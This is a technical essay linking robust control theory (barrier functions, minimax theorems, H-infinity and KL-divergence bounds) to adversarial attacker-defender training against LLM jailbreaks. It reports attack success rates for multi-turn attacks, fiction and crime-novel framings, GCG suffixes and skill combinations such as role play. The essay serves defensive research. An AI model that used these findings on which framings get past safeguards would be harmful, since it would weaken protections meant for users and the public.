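A barrier function marks a safe set by its sign, and a controller that maintains the sign keeps the system in that set. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, learn one for conversations. An embedding model turns the user's k-th query into a vector uₖ, and a network updates a state of 768 numbers by the rule xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ). A second network computes h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), the predicted probability of an unsafe answer minus that of the most likely safe rating. The barrier function is

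φₖ(x) = max over u in Uₖ₋₁ of h(x, u) + η,

where Uₖ₋₁ is the set of reasonable queries at that point and η is a safety margin. Hu and colleagues prove that the model stays safe if φ is negative at every turn and remains negative after every possible next query.

The maximum over queries represents the disturbance player, but nobody can compute it, so for training Hu and colleagues assume that the recorded attacks are the worst possible queries. In use, the filter evaluates only the current query and blocks it if h + η is at least 0. The filter doesn't correct the model's answer, whereas *BarrierSteer* (2026) does so by using barrier functions to adjust the model's activations at each token.

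The filter trained on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo also protected other models. The table shows the success rates of three multi-turn attacks without and with the filter, at η = 0.001.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.5% → 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5% → 4.0% | 45.0% → 18.0% | 40.5% → 15.0% |

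The results are very sensitive to η. Raising it from 0 to 0.001 lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 64.5 to 46.7 per cent, because the filter blocked unfamiliar exam questions. In a sample conversation that moves from heist films to planning a robbery, the filter at η = 0 blocked a query with h = 0.0002 and accepted a milder replacement with h = −0.0009. At η = 0.001, it would have blocked the replacement too.

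### From the learned state to the real conversation

These methods give a prompt something persistent to act on, which answers one objection to comparing attacker-defender training with control. The answer is most convincing for agents, because a cart total or a distance to an obstacle exists outside the language model and a simulator can measure it. The feedback is weaker in Hu and colleagues' filter, which updates its state from the user's queries alone. If two models answer the same queries differently, the filter assigns them the same state, so a model's answers affect the state only by changing what the user asks next.

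A proof about a learned state applies to the real conversation only if the error in that state is bounded, just as the small-gain theorem requires a bound on modelling errors. Hu and colleagues train their model of the conversation to minimise the average squared error on recorded dialogues. Even when that average is small, the error on an unusual query can be large, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for such queries.

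The evidence on how well the filter covers possible queries also comes from testing. According to *TRACE* (2026), which uses the filter as a baseline for its own defence, the training conversations came from four attack frameworks. Hu and colleagues trained another version without ActorAttack and Opposite-day, then tested it on both. For Llama-3-8B, attack success fell from 42.5 to 17.5 per cent on ActorAttack and from 40.5 to 15.0 per cent on Opposite-day. The filter's training therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but about one attack in six still succeeded.

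## Whether training can reach a saddle point

Attacker-defender training can fail to reach a saddle point either because the game has none or because training doesn't find it. For linear systems, solving the Riccati equation shows whether a saddle point exists and, if it does, how to compute it. For games between language models, showing that a saddle point exists and showing that training will find it require separate arguments.

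### When a saddle point exists

Von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928, and Sion published a more general one in 1958. Suppose that each player chooses from a closed, bounded set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose also that the payoff f(x, y) is continuous, convex in the minimiser's choice x and concave in the maximiser's choice y. A saddle point then exists, and the order of moves makes no difference:

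min over x of max over y of f(x, y) = max over y of min over x of f(x, y).

The payoff (x − y)² on [−1, 1], the earlier example of a game without a saddle point, violates only one of these conditions, since it is convex in y instead of concave. Its min-max is 1 and its max-min is 0, but they would be equal if the game had a saddle point.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) give the same example on [0, 1] in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*. They also prove that deciding whether a game has even an approximate saddle point is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast general method and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

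A game may have no equilibrium even if the players can make only small moves. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example of the payoff sin(x + y). Wherever both its slopes are zero, the payoff is at a peak in both variables or a trough in both, so one player can always gain from a small move.

However, if the minimiser moves first, a best choice always exists when the payoff is continuous and the players' sets of choices are closed and bounded. Jin and colleagues call this choice, together with the maximiser's best reply, a global minimax point. In the game (x − y)², it is x = 0 with y = 1 or y = −1. A developer who releases a defender also moves first, so a global minimax point would give her the best possible worst-case result even without a saddle point.

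### Randomised strategies

Randomising can restore the saddle point. If the maximiser chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average of (x − y)² is x² + 1, so the minimiser does best at x = 0. Against x = 0, no choice of y gives more than 1.

Randomising in the same way works in every finite zero-sum game. If the players choose their options with probabilities pᵢ and qⱼ, the average payoff is the sum of pᵢqⱼfᵢⱼ over all pairs. This sum is linear in each player's probabilities, so it is both convex and concave in them, and the minimax theorem applies. The attacker-defender game is finite because prompts and answers have bounded length, so it has an equilibrium in randomised strategies.

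That fact helps little in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the attacker's strategy assigns a probability to each. A defender that only decides whether to refuse or comply with each prompt has 2 to the power 10⁵⁰⁰ possible rules. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2 to the power 1.12 × 10¹¹ possible settings, so it can represent only a minute fraction of these rules.

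The minimax theorem also requires that players can mix strategies freely. Averaging the weights of two networks generally doesn't average their output probabilities, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium between one attacker network and one defender network, although it does if each side may draw a network at random from all possible versions. The safety theorems of Self-RedTeam and MAGIC assume that the trained pair is at an equilibrium, so these theorems are useful only if a pair of networks can represent an equilibrium at least approximately.

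### Gradient steps that circle the saddle point

Gradient training can move away from a saddle point even in a very simple game. The payoff xy is linear in each variable, so it is convex in x and concave in y, and its only saddle point is (0, 0). If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new values are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

When one squares and adds these, the cross terms cancel:

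x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the pair spirals outwards, completing a turn about every 63 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as far from the saddle point as when it started. A smaller step size η slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

MAGIC and robust adversarial reinforcement learning instead update the players in turn. In the game xy, alternating steps make the pair circle the saddle point without approaching it if the step size η is below 2. Updating one player N times while the other stays fixed equals one step of size Nη, so the pair moves away again if Nη exceeds 2.

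Penalizing each player for moving away from zero can make the spiral turn inwards. If the penalty adds a(x² − y²)/2 to the payoff, each simultaneous step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √((1 − aη)² + η²). With a = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps.

In H-infinity control, the penalties on control effort and disturbance energy have this form. A KL term also penalizes a model for moving away from a reference point, so it may help training converge as well as keep the text readable. But the KL term applies to output probabilities, while gradient steps change the weights, so this calculation doesn't carry over directly to networks.

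### Local minimax points

Jin and colleagues propose a target for gradient training that takes the order of moves into account. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if it meets two conditions:

- y\* is a local maximum of the payoff when x stays at x\*;
- for every small enough ε, x\* is a local minimum of the highest payoff that the maximiser can reach within distance ε of y\*.

Suppose the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y, with payoff f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y². The point (0, 0) is a local minimax point but not a local equilibrium. If y stays at 0, the payoff is −x², so the minimiser gains by moving away from x = 0. But if the maximiser can reply, it chooses y = 2.5x, which raises the payoff to 5.25x², so the minimiser loses by moving.

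They also prove that, under idealised settings and apart from degenerate cases, the stable resting points of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points. When such training settles, it has therefore found a local solution to the game. This gives a defender only a weak guarantee, because an attacker with a quite different strategy may still do better, even though no slightly altered attacker does.

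### How hard the search can be

Daskalakis and colleagues study pairs at which neither player can improve the payoff by ε with a move of length at most δ. They prove that finding such a pair is PPAD-complete, even though one always exists when δ is below √(2ε/L), where L bounds how fast the gradient can change. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. In a typical one, the solver is given the start of a path through an enormous graph and must find an end, which may be exponentially many steps away.

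Each query returns the payoff and its gradient at one pair (x, y). To find an approximate local saddle point, every algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the number of variables d, the accuracy 1/ε, or the limits on how fast the payoff and its gradient change. Gradient descent needs only about L/ε queries to find an approximate local minimum of a single function.

These proofs use constraints that link the players, so that the values allowed for y depend on x. An attacker and a defender with separate weights have no such link. Several papers from 2026 remove this restriction, for the task of finding an approximate stationary point, where neither player's gradient offers a worthwhile improvement:

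- Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that the task is PPAD-hard when each player chooses freely from the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and the payoff is smooth. No algorithm can then run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time solution.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, need no assumption about PPAD. For smooth payoffs on the same cubes, the number of queries must grow exponentially with a power of d, even when 1/ε grows only polynomially with d. Unlimited computation between queries doesn't help.
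- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, show that the task remains PPAD-hard for quadratic payoffs that contain no squared variables and in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) also proves hardness for quadratic payoffs. Both results require 1/ε to grow polynomially with the size of the problem, and it remains open whether a coarser approximation is easy.
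- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, give each player a single variable in [0, 1]. When the algorithm receives a program for a smooth payoff and its gradient, the task is hard for CLS, a class contained in PPAD. When a deterministic algorithm can only make queries, it needs at least on the order of 1/√ε of them.

The two-variable result concerns high precision. A computer could reach moderate accuracy by checking a fine grid, and 1/√ε is only 1,000 for an accuracy ε of one in a million. The exponential bounds apply to games with many variables, and language models have billions of them.

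The hardness of quadratic payoffs does not conflict with linear-quadratic control, because the hard payoffs contain products of one player's own variables, such as x₁x₂, which is neither convex nor concave. If every product paired a minimiser's variable with a maximiser's, the payoff would be convex-concave and the problem would be easy.

Even if training found a stationary point, it might not be a saddle point. In the game (x − y)², every pair with x = y is stationary, but none is a saddle point.

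### Games with helpful gradients

These theorems cover broad classes of payoffs, but some games, such as linear-quadratic ones, can be much easier. In the scalar system x' = x + u + w with γ² = 2 and the rules u = −kx and w = lx, the payoff is concave in l only for k above 3.73, and convex in k only for l below 2.73. The saddle point, at k = 4.449 and l = 2.22, lies in the region where both conditions hold, and the training failures described earlier begin outside it. In larger systems, even the set of stabilising controllers may not be convex, but Zhang and colleagues' double-loop method still converges from any robustly stabilising initial controller.

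One property that can replace convexity is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition. A function g satisfies it if there is a number μ > 0 such that, at every x,

|∇g(x)|² ≥ 2μ(g(x) − min g).

Under this condition, the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum. A function can satisfy the condition without being convex, as x² + 3 sin²x does.

Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, cite a proof that alternating gradient steps approach the only equilibrium of a zero-sum game if both players' problems satisfy the condition, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor per step. They extend the condition to games with any number of players whose rewards, like those in AdvGame, need not be opposite, and they say linear-quadratic games satisfy it.

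In these more general games, every point where every player's own gradient is zero is an equilibrium. Training approaches the set of equilibria if it updates one randomly chosen player at a time and the values stay bounded. But Chao and Etesami assume that an equilibrium exists, and a game may have several with different payoffs.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) requires the PŁ condition only for the maximiser. Finding an equilibrium can still be intractable, so the aim is a stationary point of the worst-case payoff, max over y of f(x, y). Let κ be the gradient's smoothness limit divided by μ. Gradient training reaches such a point if the maximiser's step size is larger than the minimiser's by a factor of order κ² (κ² is 10,000 when κ = 100), but it can fail if the factor is of smaller order. Double-loop training also lets the maximiser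 learn faster, since the disturbance player finishes learning before the controller moves. MAGIC instead gives the attacker and defender 15 steps each.

A convergence proof of this kind for language models would have to show that the PŁ condition holds for the attacker's weights. Zheng et al. and Paulus et al. draw on arguments that don't establish this, because they assume exact best responses or policies written as tables.

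The condition is hard to satisfy even in a small example. Suppose an attacker can write either a useless prompt with reward 0 or a working jailbreak with reward 1, and a single weight θ sets the probability of the jailbreak to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is p, its gradient is p(1 − p), and its shortfall from the maximum reward is 1 − p. The condition therefore requires μ ≤ p²(1 − p)/2. If the attacker writes the jailbreak once in a million attempts, μ can be at most 5 × 10⁻¹³. This bound approaches 0 as p does, so no positive μ works for every θ.

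An attacker's gradient can therefore be almost zero even when the attacker is far from its best response. The condition could still hold for the weights that a particular training run visits, for instance if the attacker starts with a reasonable chance of writing every useful kind of attack.

### Keeping many attackers and defenders

Double-oracle methods search for a randomised equilibrium by building up a list of strategies for each player:

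1. Start each list with one or a few strategies.
2. Compute the payoff for every pairing and solve this small game, usually with randomised strategies.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture among all possible strategies, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat until neither best response improves on the current mixture.

In a finite game the lists cannot grow forever, so the procedure ends at an equilibrium. In the earlier example, (x − y)², suppose both players start at 1. The maximiser's best response is −1, and the minimiser then moves to −1 as well. Once both lists contain −1 and 1, each player chooses between them with equal probability, and the average payoff is 2. The minimiser's best response to this mixture is x = 0, which lowers the payoff to 1. If the maximiser keeps the same mixture while the minimiser plays 0, neither player can do better.

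Computing each best response for a language model would require a full training run, and the result would only be approximate. Population methods use such approximate responses and train new models against a mixture of saved ones. GPT-Red already trained against several defenders, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests using a diverse pool of them in future work.

A mixture of defenders also gives weaker protection when attackers can retry, because the equilibrium limits only the average damage per attempt. If a jailbreak works on one defender in ten and each attempt meets a randomly chosen defender, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

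A list of saved attacks approximates the worst case only if it covers the attack set well. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems* that replacing all possible attacks with a random sample produces an error at most proportional to the coverage radius. This radius is the greatest distance from any allowed attack to the nearest sampled one. Their method also uses the gradient at each sampled point, which reduces the error to the order of the radius squared.

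But the radius shrinks slowly as samples are added in high dimensions, and a latent perturbation has thousands of dimensions. Halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as many samples in 10 dimensions and about 10³⁰ times as many in 100.

### Flat training curves

Training on (x − y)² can settle at the worst possible choice for the minimiser. Suppose x starts at 0.1 and y at 0, and both players update simultaneously with step size 0.1. The minimiser moves towards y while the maximiser moves away from x, so both values fall together. After 50 steps y reaches its lower limit of −1. The minimiser then catches up, and the payoff falls to 0 and stays there. A maximiser that jumped to y = 1 would now get 4, even though the payoff curve looks like a complete win for the minimiser. If the minimiser had instead played x = 0, its best choice, the maximiser could get at most 1.

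The co-training curves in *Learning to Attack and Defend* raise the same concern. The attacker, which had already trained against a fixed model, started with high rewards. The defender then improved, and both players' rewards fluctuated before levelling off after about 500 steps. Runs lasted at most 500 steps, so the curves give little evidence about what would have happened later. The main results come from one run per setting.

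The researchers chose the defender from the point in training where the attack reward levelled off, because they thought further training might overfit it to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. To study this narrowing, they trained three more attackers against GPT-4.1. Without a correction for it, the attacker presented almost every request as material for a thriller or crime novel, and 83.9 per cent of its attacks succeeded. A bonus for more random token choices led to some other settings, such as a documentary or a training course, but lowered the success rate to 73.4 per cent. Another method of maintaining randomness changed neither the success rate nor the dominant strategy. The researchers conclude that the reward reinforces whichever framing already works and provides no gradient towards others, as in the example of the rarely written jailbreak.

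The co-trained defender remained vulnerable to attacks that the attacker it trained with had not learned to write. Against the stronger of two versions, 24.0 per cent of DAN prompts and 21.2 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts succeeded. An attacker free to send those prompts could probably have increased its reward, so the pair was probably not at an equilibrium. This inference is uncertain because the tests used different judges and requests from training, which also rewarded the attacker for coherence and for following an assigned strategy.

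A reward curve can also level off because the learning signal has disappeared. As in MAGIC, a group of attempts with identical rewards contributes no gradient. When co-training started with an untrained attacker, the defender soon dominated, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. On average over three runs, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the finished defender 32.1 per cent of the time, compared with 21.8 per cent when the attacker had trained beforehand.

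None of these curves shows the outward spiral of the game xy, and OpenAI's comparison of saved attackers and defenders showed no sign of a cycle either. In the published runs, the more common problem seems to be that attackers settle too early on a narrow set of attacks. However, a cycle between equally effective strategies might not show up in an average reward.

The hardness theorems show that no algorithm works efficiently on every payoff in a broad class, but they don't show that a particular training run will fail. Their proofs construct payoffs that encode logical circuits or path-following puzzles, and a judge's scores need not resemble these. Minimising a neural network's loss can also be intractable in the worst case, yet it often works well in practice.

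A flat training curve doesn't show that a run has reached an equilibrium. To test that, researchers can freeze the defender and train new attackers against it from several starting points, then freeze the original attacker and train new defenders the same way. If any new model earns a higher reward than the one it replaces, the original pair was not at an equilibrium. If none does, a better strategy may still exist that training didn't find.

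## Whether attacks in text can be priced as disturbances are

Even a defender at a saddle point would have no gain bound without a measure of attack size. In H-infinity control, the size of a disturbance is its energy, which an engineer can measure without knowing what damage the disturbance does. If the system has finite gain, a low-energy disturbance can do only a little damage. Text has no obvious equivalent, because adding "not" to a request can reverse its meaning and a paraphrase ten times as long can preserve it.

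The best candidate for a penalty on attacks is the KL penalty that AdvGame and Self-RedTeam already subtract from the attacker's reward. It applies to the attacker's whole distribution of prompts rather than to a single prompt. Control theorists, who call KL divergence relative entropy, were using it long before anyone trained language models as attackers.

### Relative entropy in robust control

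In *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) assume that the designer has a nominal probability distribution for the noise, and that the true distribution has bounded relative entropy with respect to it. The disturbance player chooses the true distribution.

For normally distributed noise, a penalty on relative entropy reduces to a penalty on energy. Suppose the noise consists of independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the opponent shifts their means by a vector w. Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, shows that the relative entropy is then |w|²/2. A penalty of β per unit of relative entropy therefore equals a penalty of β/2 per unit of energy, so β corresponds to 2γ². He also shows that relative-entropy constraints allow every modelling error that the corresponding H-infinity norm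 bound allows.

They allow other changes too. In one of Petersen's examples, the noise is a single normal variable, the cost is half its square, and the opponent has a budget of 0.5. If the opponent can only shift the mean, it can raise the average cost from 0.5 to 1. If it can choose any distribution within the budget, it can raise the average cost to 1.57 by leaving the mean at 0 and increasing the variance to about 3.1.

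Economists adopted the method for decision makers who distrust their own models. In *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) describe a game against a "malevolent" agent who distorts the model's probabilities and is penalized according to the relative entropy of the distortion. They build on work that draws on Başar and Bernhard's book on H-infinity control and on the paper by Petersen, James and Dupuis. *Stochastic uncertain systems subject to relative entropy constraints* (2007) studies how relative entropy relates to induced norms, the general term for gains. The KL penalty is therefore connected to H-infinity control, although developers of language models adopted it for other reasons.

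### A bound for every attacker

Let p be the reference distribution over prompts and q the distribution of any attacker. Let h(x), between 0 and 1, be the average harm that the defender's answers to prompt x cause. The distance of the attacker from the reference is

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))],

where E_q denotes the average over the attacker's prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For every attacker q and every price β > 0,

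E_q[h] ≤ β log E_p[exp(h/β)] + β KL(q‖p).

Petersen proves the general form of this inequality. The proof starts from one particular attacker,

q\*(x) = p(x) exp(h(x)/β)/Z, where Z = E_p[exp(h/β)].

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives h(x) = β log Z + β log(q\*(x)/p(x)). Now average over the prompts of any attacker q, and write log(q\*/p) as log(q/p) − log(q/q\*):

E_q[h] = β log Z + β KL(q‖p) − β KL(q‖q\*).

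A KL distance is never negative, so dropping the last term gives the bound. The two sides are equal only when q = q\*, so q\* is the best attacker for a given β. It can write the same prompts as the reference model but gives more probability to harmful ones. At β = 0.1, the probability of a prompt that always causes harm, relative to that of a harmless one, rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

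The completed square in H-infinity control has the same structure. If the scalar system starts from a state x(0) and the controller is u = −px, where p is now the Riccati solution, then over a long run in which the state returns to rest,

∫|z|² dt = p·x(0)² + γ²∫|w|² dt − γ²∫|w − px/γ²|² dt.

The terms correspond as follows.

| | H-infinity control | KL bound |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Output energy | Average harm, E_q[h] |
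| Charge for the attack | γ² × disturbance energy | β × KL(q‖p) |
| Baseline, present without any attack | p·x(0)², which is zero from rest | β log E_p[exp(h/β)] |
| Worst opponent | w = px/γ² | q\* |
| Shortfall of any other opponent | γ²∫\|w − px/γ²\|² dt | β KL(q‖q\*) |

A control system that starts at rest and receives no disturbance produces no output, but a language model may answer some ordinary prompts harmfully. The KL baseline, which is the average harm when the attacker's prompts follow the reference distribution, is zero only if no reference prompt causes harm. Otherwise, average harm divided by KL distance grows without limit as the attacker approaches the reference, so the inequality bounds harm by the baseline plus a term that depends on distance, and doesn't give a pure gain.

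The bounds also differ for large attacks. The H-infinity bound is equally informative for small and large disturbances. The KL bound keeps growing with the KL divergence, but harm can never exceed 1, so beyond about 1/β nats the bound is higher than the maximum possible harm.

### A defender that fails once in a million

Consider a defender that fails completely on one reference prompt in a million and causes no harm on the rest. Then

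Z = 1 + 10⁻⁶ (exp(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1 this is 1.022, so the baseline is 0.1 × log 1.022, or about 0.002. At β = 0.01 the exponential is e¹⁰⁰, and the baseline is about 0.86. The table adds the penalty for distance and compares the result with the most harm any attacker at that distance could cause.

| Distance from the reference | Bound at β = 0.1 | Bound at β = 0.01 | Greatest possible average harm |
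|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.002 | 0.862 | 0.000001 |
| 1 nat | 0.102 | 0.872 | 0.095 |
| 5 nats | 0.502 | 0.912 | 0.411 |
| 10 nats | 1.002 | 0.962 | 0.763 |
| 13.8 nats | 1.384 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 120 nats | 12.002 | 2.062 | 1 |

An attacker that always sends the same prompt x is −log p(x) nats from the reference model, where p(x) is the probability that model assigns to x. If the model's log loss averages 2 nats per token, a typical probability of about one in seven, a 60-token prompt is 120 nats away. At that distance, neither penalty gives a useful bound.

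Changing β would not help, because the last column already uses the best β for each distance. Petersen proves that the result is exact for costs that can grow without limit, and direct calculation confirms that it is exact here. An attacker that sends only the failing prompts, in their reference proportions, is log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats from the reference distribution and always succeeds. To rule out complete failure at 120 nats, the defender's failure rate on reference prompts would have to be below e⁻¹²⁰, or about one in 10⁵². Proving this would amount to showing that no prompt with a reference probability of e⁻¹²⁰ or more fails.

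The penalty weight β also changes what the best attacker does. At β = 0.1, q\* sends failing prompts only 2.2 per cent of the time, because a higher share would add more to the penalty than to the reward. As β falls, the share rises to half near β = 0.072 and to almost 100 per cent at β = 0.01. An attacker trained with a KL penalty can therefore have a low success rate because β is high, even if the defender has failures that an attacker without the penalty could exploit.

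### The prices used in training

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* uses β = 0.1 for AdvGame, while Self-RedTeam uses 0.01. The formula can't use these values directly, because neither method scores harm from 0 to 1.

AdvGame's rewards have no fixed range, since the judge's comparisons only imply them. If the judge prefers a successful attack to a failed one 99 per cent of the time, the two attacks' rewards differ by 4.6. Dividing 0.1 by 4.6 gives a penalty weight of about 0.022 on the scale from 0 to 1. With that weight, the baseline for the defender above would be about 0.70.

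In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues subtract the penalty token by token and then standardise the result, which rescales reward and penalty together. The penalty per unit of harm therefore depends on the range of the rewards. MAGIC's reward values have a range of 3, so 0.01 would become about 0.003. The worked figures illustrate the formula and are not guarantees for AdvGame, Self-RedTeam or any other system.

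### Estimating the baseline

Petersen can calculate the baseline from Riccati equations because the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is normal. For a language model, a developer would have to estimate the baseline by sampling reference prompts. If three million prompts produced no failures, she could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a million fails. The bound would cover every attacker within a few nats of the reference distribution, including those that nobody has trained.

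The baseline also makes it possible, in principle, to train a defender without an attacker. Petersen replaces the game with risk-sensitive control, which minimises the expected exponential of the cost under nominal noise. The corresponding defender would minimise E_p[exp(h/β)] on reference prompts alone. But a sample of 100,000 prompts has only a 10 per cent chance of including one of the failures on which this average depends. A trained attacker can find these rare failures much faster than random sampling.

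### How far real attackers are from the reference

The penalty on KL distance doesn't limit real attackers, just as the penalty on energy doesn't limit the wind. In both cases the bound is useful only if the disturbances that actually occur are small enough. For wind, engineers can check this by measuring gusts.

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, limit relative entropy because the decision maker worries about models that are hard to distinguish from her own with the data she has. If the true distribution is 0.01 nats per observation from her model, 500 observations provide about 5 nats of evidence against her model, or odds of about 150 to 1. She can ignore much larger errors because they would already have shown up in the data.

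This reasoning doesn't apply to a jailbreak, which may need to succeed only once and can do damage before anyone collects data. Distance from the reference is also a poor sign of malice. An innocent user who always sends the same 60-token question is as far from the reference as an attacker who always sends a jailbreak of the same probability.

The reasoning works better for a service's traffic as a whole. Suppose 1 per cent of prompts are copies of one successful jailbreak, 120 nats from the reference, and the rest follow the reference distribution. The combined traffic is then only 1.14 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1, the bound on average harm for the defender above is 0.117, and the actual average is 0.01. The bound is valid and below 1, but it limits only the average harm over all users, not the harm from a particular user who sends the jailbreak.

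A developer can also choose a reference distribution closer to the expected attacks. Suppose it is an equal mixture of 1,000 attack generators, and the defender fails on one prompt in a million from this mixture. No generator produces any prompt more than 1,000 times as often as the mixture does, so none can have a success rate above one in 1,000. The KL bound is much weaker. Each generator is at most 6.9 nats from the mixture, and at that distance the tightest KL bound on the success rate is 0.55. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is therefore a better measure than KL for attackers whose style the reference already includes, but it may be enormous for a new style of attack.

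Finite KL distance also requires the reference model to give a nonzero probability to every prompt the attacker sends. Hansen and colleagues note a corresponding restriction in their models, where an opponent with finite relative entropy can change the average direction of a random process but not its volatility. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so the distance stays finite. But if it gives each token of a nonsensical 20-token suffix a probability of one in 100,000, the suffix alone adds about 230 nats to the distance. The bound offers no protection at that distance, and AdvGame's defender was also weaker against such strings.

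### Counting adversarial tokens

Another possible measure of an attack is its length. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies suffix attacks, which add a string of tokens to a harmful request. Longer suffixes tend to be more effective but take more memory and time to find, so training on short ones would save both if the protection carried over to longer ones.

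Their theorem concerns a simplified transformer with one linear attention layer. Its input is a list of solved regression examples followed by a question, and it must predict the answer. The opponent appends M further examples and can move each one by up to a fixed distance to make the squared prediction error as large as possible. After adversarial training with M_train such examples, the bound on the error under attack by M_test examples depends on a term of order

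√M_test / M_train.

Therefore, if attackers make their part of the input four times as long, the trainer needs to make hers only twice as long to keep this term unchanged.

Fu and colleagues then trained five open-weight language models on suffixes found by GCG, the gradient-guided search. Attack success rose with the same ratio. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30 per cent in every experiment. This is evidence that robustness can extend to longer attacks of the same kind. But the theorem bounds a regression error in a linear model, and the language-model experiments measure success rates for particular searches. Neither bounds the harm that the best 120-token suffix could do.

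A limit on length alone is also not enough. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of linear transformers, in which changing a single example was always enough for a successful attack if the change could be arbitrarily large. They therefore also limit the size of each change, to reflect that a real attacker must choose tokens from a finite vocabulary. This second limit is a norm limit like the one on latent perturbations, and it raises the same problem of how to translate it into text.

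With actual tokens, one can in principle prove a guarantee by trying every suffix. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 tests per second, checking one harmful request against all one-token suffixes takes 100 seconds. Checking all two-token suffixes takes 116 days, and checking all three-token suffixes takes about 32,000 years. The guarantee would cover only that request and only text added at its end.

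### Counting skills

Counting tokens does not distinguish a fluent story from a string of nonsense of the same length. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, presented at ICML 2026, instead describes attacks by the skills they combine, such as role play, metaphor, fiction and hypothetical scenarios. For example, an attacker might put a harmful request into a poem or a conversation between fictional characters.

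The analysis derives the attacker's theoretical best response, characterises the game's equilibria and finds that the attacker has inherent advantages. Defence is difficult partly because skills can combine in more ways than anyone can realistically monitor. A practical version of the best-response attack outperformed existing methods across several models and benchmarks, which suggests that the analysis is at least partly right about how jailbreaks work.

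An attack's size could be measured by the number of tactics it combines. The 35 jailbreak tactics listed in Liu and colleagues' study form 7,175 combinations of up to three tactics and 384,167 of up to five. A developer testing one combination per second could try all 384,167 once in about four and a half days. But each combination can be worded in a vast number of ways, and the failure of one wording is little evidence that the others would fail. An attacker may also invent a tactic that isn't on the list.

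The same analysis derives a provably optimal defence. No other defence in the model does better, but harm can still be high, because even the optimal defence will often fail if the attacker has a large enough advantage. A gain bound would have to set an upper limit on harm for a given number of skills, however those skills are expressed.

### Is the attack set unbounded?

An attacker can rephrase a request endlessly without changing its meaning, so one objection to any comparison with control is that text attacks have no natural bound. AdvGame's faithfulness judge, for example, excludes prompts that are unfaithful in meaning but assigns no size to the rest, and AdvGame's formal definition allows prompts of any length.

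Real attacks are finite because models accept a limited amount of text. In AdvGame's tests, the attacker could write at most 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of the maximum length. Because the set of possible prompts is finite, a worst one must exist. But harm cannot exceed 1 in any case, so we still don't know how harmful the worst prompt is.

The H-infinity guarantee also covers disturbances of any finite energy, so an attack set need not be bounded. The more serious problem with text is that changing a single token can move harm from 0 to 1. Averaging over a distribution of prompts smooths out this jump, which makes the KL bound possible. In that bound, a small attack is a small shift in the distribution, such as one malicious user among many ordinary ones.

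The argument that attackers have limited effort is stronger than the argument that their prompts have limited length. Attackers succeed more often with more attempts, so one could measure harm per attempt or per dollar. However, an attacker needs to find a working prompt only once and can then share it with others, who can use it with almost no effort, whereas a gust of wind requires energy each time. A bound based on effort would also need a proof that no search method, including any invented later, finds a working prompt with less effort.

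An operator can at least limit the number of attempts by closing the accounts of users who keep trying. If each attempt has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of success, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier ones, then 50 attempts have at most a 5 per cent chance. But the operator still needs a bound on each attempt that holds for prompts the attacker chooses.
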